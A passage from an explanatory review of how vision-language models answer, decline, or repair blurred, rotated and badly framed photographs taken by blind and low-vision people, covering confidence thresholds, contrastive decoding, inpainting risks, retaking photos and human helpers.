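The rule works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. A threshold chosen on sharp web pictures may produce many more errors on blurred photographs, so developers need to check it on photographs taken by BLV people. Prakash and colleagues make the more general point that a threshold is reliable only to the extent that the validation data resemble the data in use.

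In tests on four datasets, including VizWiz-VQA, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 81% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also reran each question with degraded and blank pictures and recorded how the answers changed. On VizWiz, these changes separated the types of outcome better than confidence did, scoring 0.82 against 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Because the researchers put all wrong VizWiz answers in a single category, this seems close to separating right answers from wrong ones. But when they combined the changes with confidence using simple formulas, the combined scores ranked answers worse than confidence alone. A developer would probably have to learn the combination from labelled photographs, and each question would take seven or eight runs of the model.

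Telling the model that it may decline is easier, but the wording matters. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small models on pictures with fog or murky water. In thick fog, one Qwen model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of questions, but chose "I don't know" for only 53%. Another model, Smol-2.2B, chose the longer option for 96% of questions about clear pictures, which would make it useless.

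Tests may also make models look more cautious than they are in use. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks explicitly ask a model to identify unanswerable questions, whereas a user just asks what the tin is. Even in tests, models struggle to decline at the right moment. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on questions about where things are, and when something blocked the view, no model got above 55% on both precision and recall.

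### Recent results on unanswerable VizWiz questions

Some methods for reducing invented answers make it harder for a model to decline to answer. Visual contrastive decoding runs the model on both the real picture and a copy covered in noise, then favours words that score higher with the real picture, since words that score equally well with the noisy copy may be guesses. But a model is more likely to answer "unknown" when the picture is noisy, so the method tends to remove that answer too. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that nine models using the standard method declined three times in 21,816 responses about pictures of food.

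Adding an instruction to decline doesn't fully solve this if it goes to the model with both pictures. Let *g* and *c* be a word's scores for the real picture with and without the instruction, and *h* and *r* the same for the noisy picture. With the strength of the contrast set to *α*, the usual combination and Zhang and colleagues' replacement are

$$
s_{\text{usual}}=(1+\alpha)g-\alpha h,\qquad s_{\text{new}}=g+\alpha(c-r).
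$$

In an invented example, the score of "unknown" minus the score of "strawberries" for the blurred tin of kidney beans is 2 for *g*, 5 for *h*, −3 for *c* and −2 for *r*. With *α* = 1, the usual formula gives 4 − 5 = −1, and the model answers "strawberries". The new formula gives 2 + (−3 + 2) = 1, and the model declines to answer. The new formula keeps the effect of the instruction on the real picture and uses the noisy picture only to measure how much the answer depends on what is visible.

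Zhang and colleagues tested this on 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of them unanswerable. They gave credit both for correct answers and for declining unanswerable questions. Two versions of the new method beat the best competing method for each of the nine models, by averages of 7.4 and 8.4 points. But most of the competing methods included no instruction to decline, so some of that lead may come from the instruction alone.

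A stricter measure gives no points for declining to answer and subtracts points for wrong answers. Both versions still beat standard contrastive decoding for all nine models, whether the penalty for an error was 1, 10 or 100 points. Part of the improvement therefore comes from fewer errors. The method requires access to the model's word scores and took 1.41 times as long as the usual combination, so it suits a developer who runs an open model better than one who pays for access to a chatbot.

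Refusing to answer at all can also withhold useful information. Garg and colleagues recommend partial abstention, in which the model leaves out only the details it is unsure of, such as the brand on the cropped box of Sprite Zero. The person can then decide whether to take another photograph. They also suggest comparing several answers to the same photograph and keeping the parts that agree, though a model can make the same mistake every time.

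### Repairing the picture

Rotation is the safest flaw to repair, because turning a picture by 90 degrees loses no detail. A phone's motion sensor can correct for the way the person holds the phone, but not for a box lying on its side. Software can instead try all four orientations and keep the one in which it finds the most readable text.

Deblurring is riskier. Blur weakens fine detail much more than large shapes. If *X* is the original strength of a certain level of detail, *K* the share that survives the blur, and *N* the random noise from the camera, the photograph contains

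$$
Y=KX+N,\qquad\text{and dividing by }K\text{ gives}\qquad \frac{Y}{K}=X+\frac{N}{K}.
$$

Suppose *X* is 10 and *N* is 1. For the outline of a tin, *K* might be 0.9, and the noise rises only to 1.1. For the strokes of small print, *K* might be 0.02, and the noise rises to 50, five times the strength of the letters. Modern deblurring models avoid this noise by adding detail typical of the sharp pictures they were trained on, so a restored medicine label can show the wrong dose.

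Inpainting fills in missing parts of a picture. Garg and colleagues propose using it to produce several repaired versions of each badly framed photograph, so that people don't have to take more photos. But the software has no access to the missing part, so it generates something that fits the visible part, based on the pictures it was trained on. If half a label is missing and three soups share the visible half, the software may fill in the name of any of them, most likely the one that is most common on the web.

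Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, measured how restoring damaged pictures affects their captions. They covered or degraded the middle of each picture, restored it with versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and compared captions of the original and restored pictures. The restored pictures looked plausible, but their captions changed "a man in a blue shirt" to a woman and a blue and white plane to "a blue truck with a tail". Removing the centre completely did more harm than blurring or compressing it, as expected if the remaining traces limit what the generator can make up.

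The captioning models had no information about which parts of the picture were real. Captions were better when the restored picture was closer to the original, but an app has no original to compare it with. The study used everyday scenes, medical images and charts, and didn't test deblurring. It mostly filled in the centre of the picture, whereas BLV people's photographs tend to lose an edge. Its examples still show how a generator can replace a missing fact with a wrong one that the user can't detect.

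Generating several versions would reveal some of these inventions. If ten versions of the soda box show Pepsi six times, Dr Pepper three times and Sprite once, the brand is a guess. Even if all ten showed the same brand, it could still be wrong, because they come from the same generator and may share its bias towards a popular brand. An app could reasonably use a repaired picture to locate the text, then read the text only from the original.

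### More frames, or a person

Taking another photograph can add information that repairing the first one cannot recover. If each attempt has an even chance of being legible, four independent attempts have a 94% chance of including at least one legible picture. But frames taken a moment apart are seldom independent. For example, all four may show the back of a tin and miss the brand.

Turning the object is more useful. One survey respondent described "lots of rotating the can to piece together the information". Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite tests of Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reading device, that found the tools recognised every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Those tools are now old, but a single photo still can't show every side of a bottle. With video, an app can pick the sharpest view of each part and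 join the text together. This uses more battery power and processing time, and may capture more private things in the background. The software could also join text from two different packets if both appear in the video.

A person can notice a problem that the software missed and ask what the user is trying to do. In the survey, 53% of respondents would mostly rely on people when safety mattered most, and 44% when accuracy did. But 56% would mostly use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, often because they were embarrassed to show personal things to someone. When the concern was data privacy, 47% preferred people. One respondent called this choice "a catch-22", because an AI company may store the photo and a human helper may copy down what it shows.

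Human help also takes time and depends on someone being available. If an app used the threshold of 0.7 from the earlier example and sent every question it declined to a person, helpers would receive 35 of 100 questions and spend 105 minutes on them, at three minutes a call. Sending a helper only the original photo would often be pointless because the photo doesn't show the label. On a live call, the helper can ask the user to turn the packet round.

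Services have begun to combine AI and human help. The Braille Monitor (2025) reported that Aira would offer an AI interpreter in the same app as its human agents, but would exclude outdoor navigation at first, partly for safety. Google and Aira also tested a prototype of such an interpreter with "live, professional, human oversight", according to Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*. Constant oversight costs much more than occasional calls, but a helper who is already watching can catch confident wrong answers that an app would let through if it called for help only when confidence was low. Users may not catch these errors either, since more than half of the survey's respondents rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

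### Who should have to adapt?

Guidance relies on the user to take pictures that suit the model. Garg and colleagues object to making this the main remedy and argue that developers should treat flawed photographs as normal input and improve the models first. Some respondents had other disabilities that made it hard to hold a phone steady or turn it to a particular angle, and one said that for many people blind since birth, dealing with photos "completely escapes us". A sighted person can send a crooked photo and still get an answer, so it seems unfair to expect better photography from someone who can't see the screen.

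The main reply is that a better model can't recover information that isn't in the picture. *VB* (2026), a benchmark for judging what an image shows, cites the point that many questions are unanswerable even with perfect vision because the relevant fact is hidden or outside the frame. Garg and colleagues accept that people will sometimes have to take another photo.

The researchers' product test gives a rough idea of how often a better model would be enough and how often the user would need to take another photograph. GPT-4.1 failed on 284 flawed photographs whose products the researchers could verify, so a better model could in principle get these right without asking the user for anything more. Many of the 566 they couldn't verify would need to be retaken, but some showed only a barcode, which an app could look up in a product database.

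An app can limit the extra work by trying the ordinary photo first and asking for another only when it can tell the user what is missing, such as the right-hand side of the label. It should also offer to call a person at that point, because someone with a tremor may not manage a steadier photo even with good instructions.
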